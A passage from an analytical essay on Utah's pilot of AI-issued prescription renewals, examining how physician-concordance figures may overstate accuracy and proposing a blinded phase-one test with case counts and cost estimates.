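|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 97 percent figure is inflated because the second physicians read only the cases to which the first had objected, so their review could only raise the approval rate. If they had also read the 655 approved cases and objected to 9 percent of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83 percent of the AI's recommended renewals.

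*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its Medical Licensing Board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, but gives no figures. To compare these rates fairly, a second physician would have to read a random sample of all the cases. Even then, two physicians who had seen the AI's recommendation might agree because both had followed it.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, so they may also have had a reason to approve. The larger problem is that careless reviewing raises concordance. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends renewal in 6 percent of cases, and physicians never object to a correct recommendation. Physicians who catch nine in ten errors would report 94.6 percent concordance, and the system would fail Legion's first threshold. If they caught only one in four, they would report 98.5 percent, and the system would pass.

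Physicians objected to 9 percent of the recommendations even though they could see the AI's answer, and Doctronic can use those objections to learn which information the system fails to collect. The reviews also stop unsuitable renewals from reaching a pharmacy.

The finding about excessive caution is harder to use. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to a comment in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. A retuned system would make different decisions, so the Office could not rely on the earlier 91 percent when deciding whether to move it to phase two.

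### The Board's objections and the state's reply

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They said they had learned of it only after it started. They also argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, since a patient may need a different dose or have developed a new side effect.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still checked every renewal. They invited the Board to examine the concordance figures and help assess future proposals.

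This was a good answer to the claim that patients were already in danger, but a weaker one to concerns about phases two and three, because the Office would use the concordance figures to decide whether physicians could stop checking renewals in advance. The campaign group Public Citizen made the related criticism in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

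The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) responds to another criticism, that Doctronic's system can check which drugs a patient has collected but not the patient's full health record. That record might contain a recent blood test or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The Office replied that ordinary renewals often rest on limited information too. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense emergency refills without the prescriber's approval.

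Comparing the AI with ordinary practice is the right approach, but the memorandum also explains why this defence is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results also matter most in long-term illness. The Office still decided not to require access to health records, partly because an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and that it record patients' reasons for declining.

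Some objections led to firmer changes. The Office removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the approved list and proposed extra questions and physician visits for patients taking blood thinners. It also told Doctronic to delete a clause saying the company could not be liable for malpractice. Michelle Mello of Stanford had criticised the contract as unclear about who would be accountable if the AI harmed a patient.

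### The pilots since October 2026

Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, and the Utah Office of AI Policy had begun an independent review of the company's data. The Office's earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said nobody had reported a serious safety incident in the first three months. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit, and the Office did not yet have strong evidence that patients benefited. The original agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the Office extended it.

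In the meantime, the state approved three more pilots. August AI will handle renewals, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes, and Nolla Health's system issues initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians approve every Nolla prescription for the first 100 patients, review every prescription afterwards for the next 500, and then check weekly samples. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases.

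The safeguards are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To move to the next stage, the system must reach at least 95 percent concordance over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refuse the case or pass it to a person. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for outside auditors to validate the company's statistics and forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Outside clinical and technical evaluators will also assess new applicants before approval.

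Outside auditors can discover whether a company has miscounted or left out awkward cases. But an audit that only confirms that physicians agreed with 96 percent of recommendations does not show what they would have decided without seeing the recommendations. The Office's descriptions of the newer pilots do not mention requiring physicians to decide before seeing the recommendation.

### Phase one as a blinded test

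The state could run a blinded test in phase one without reducing patients' protection:

1. The AI interviews the patient and decides whether to renew the prescription or pass the case to a physician. The software hides this decision.

2. A physician reads the interview and the dispensing record, then makes the same choice. Both sides give a short reason on the same form.

3. If both choose renewal, the prescription goes to the pharmacy. If both want a physician involved, one contacts the patient.

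4. If they disagree, a clinician who does not work for the company sees both decisions in random order, without knowing which is the AI's, and chooses the better one or declares a tie. No drug goes to the pharmacy under the pilot until a physician has approved it. A pharmacist may be able to provide an emergency supply to a patient who is about to run out.

5. The Office applies a pass mark that it published before the first case.

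Blinding should be easier than with housing decisions, because a renewal needs a sentence of reasons instead of a letter. A judge might still guess that the more cautious decision is the AI's, so the Office should ask judges at the end whether they did.

The physicians would decide before the AI could influence them, as did the veterinary radiologists who answered first. The AI would also get credit for detecting something the physician overlooked. Currently, such a case counts against the AI if the physician mistakenly objects, and the second physician only sometimes corrects this.

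The main drawback of a blinded test is the number of cases it needs. In Utah's first results, physicians disagreed with the AI on about 15 percent of requests, made up of 6.5 percent in which it recommended renewal and 8.7 percent in which it was too cautious. If blinded physicians disagreed equally often, 250 requests would produce only 38 discordant cases, and the win rate would be uncertain by about 16 points either way. To get the 561 discordant cases that the benefits office needed for a five-point margin, Utah would need about 3,700 requests.

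| For 3,700 requests | Current phase one | Blinded phase one |
|---|---|---|
| First physician | 617 hours | 617 hours |
| Second physician, or three blinded judges for each discordant case | 40 hours | 280 hours |
| Check of 300 agreed cases | None | 50 hours |
| Total | 657 hours | 947 hours |

These figures assume ten minutes per reading. Physicians would probably need longer to reach their own decision than to approve the AI's, and they might disagree with it more often if they could not see its answer. The extra 290 hours are still modest for a system that might later renew prescriptions across the state. For a company with few patients, the wait for 3,700 requests would be a bigger problem than the physicians' time.

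The Office could start more cheaply with old cases. Doctronic has to log every decision, so independent evaluators could remove the AI's recommendations from past interviews and ask other physicians to decide. The evaluators would need no new patients and could finish within weeks. They could also add seeded cases, such as a patient on a blood thinner who mentions unusual bruising.

The Office should report cases where the AI was more cautious separately from cases where it was readier to renew. A needless escalation wastes a patient's time, but a wrong renewal can cause bleeding or kidney damage. Of 38 discordant cases, about 22 would be of the first kind and 16 of the second. If judges liked the AI's caution, the system could pass on its overall score while losing most of the 16 cases that matter more for safety.

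The test would still miss anything the AI did not ask about, because the physician reads the same interview. To find such gaps, the Office could have physicians conduct their own interviews with a random tenth of patients. It could also give physicians the full health record in a random half of the cases where patients agree to share it. If those physicians refused far more renewals than physicians without the record, and independent judges with the record agreed with the refusals, the Office would have a strong reason to reconsider its decision not to require access to the record.

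Judges also would not know what happened to patients after the renewal. The Office would have to follow patients for months to learn whether they kept taking their drugs or went to hospital, and it would need a comparison group. People who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier than other patients. The Office acknowledges it does not know how self-selection affects the results.

### When a human issues every decision

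The American Arbitration Association, which administers private settlements of legal disputes, avoids the question of when to remove the human. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the final version, so every case in effect stays in Utah's phase one.

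In Utah's later phases, a licensed physician's name will also appear on every renewal, but that physician may never have read the case. The arbitrator has personally reviewed the decision he or she is responsible for, so the losing party has someone who can answer for the award. However, the arbitrator may still defer to a well-written draft.

The Association does not need to prove that its system can work alone, but it could easily find out how much the system's draft influences its arbitrators. A second arbitrator would decide a sample of disputes without seeing the draft, and a third would compare the two awards blind. Documents-only disputes suit this test better than prescriptions do, because the person and the machine can be given exactly the same evidence.
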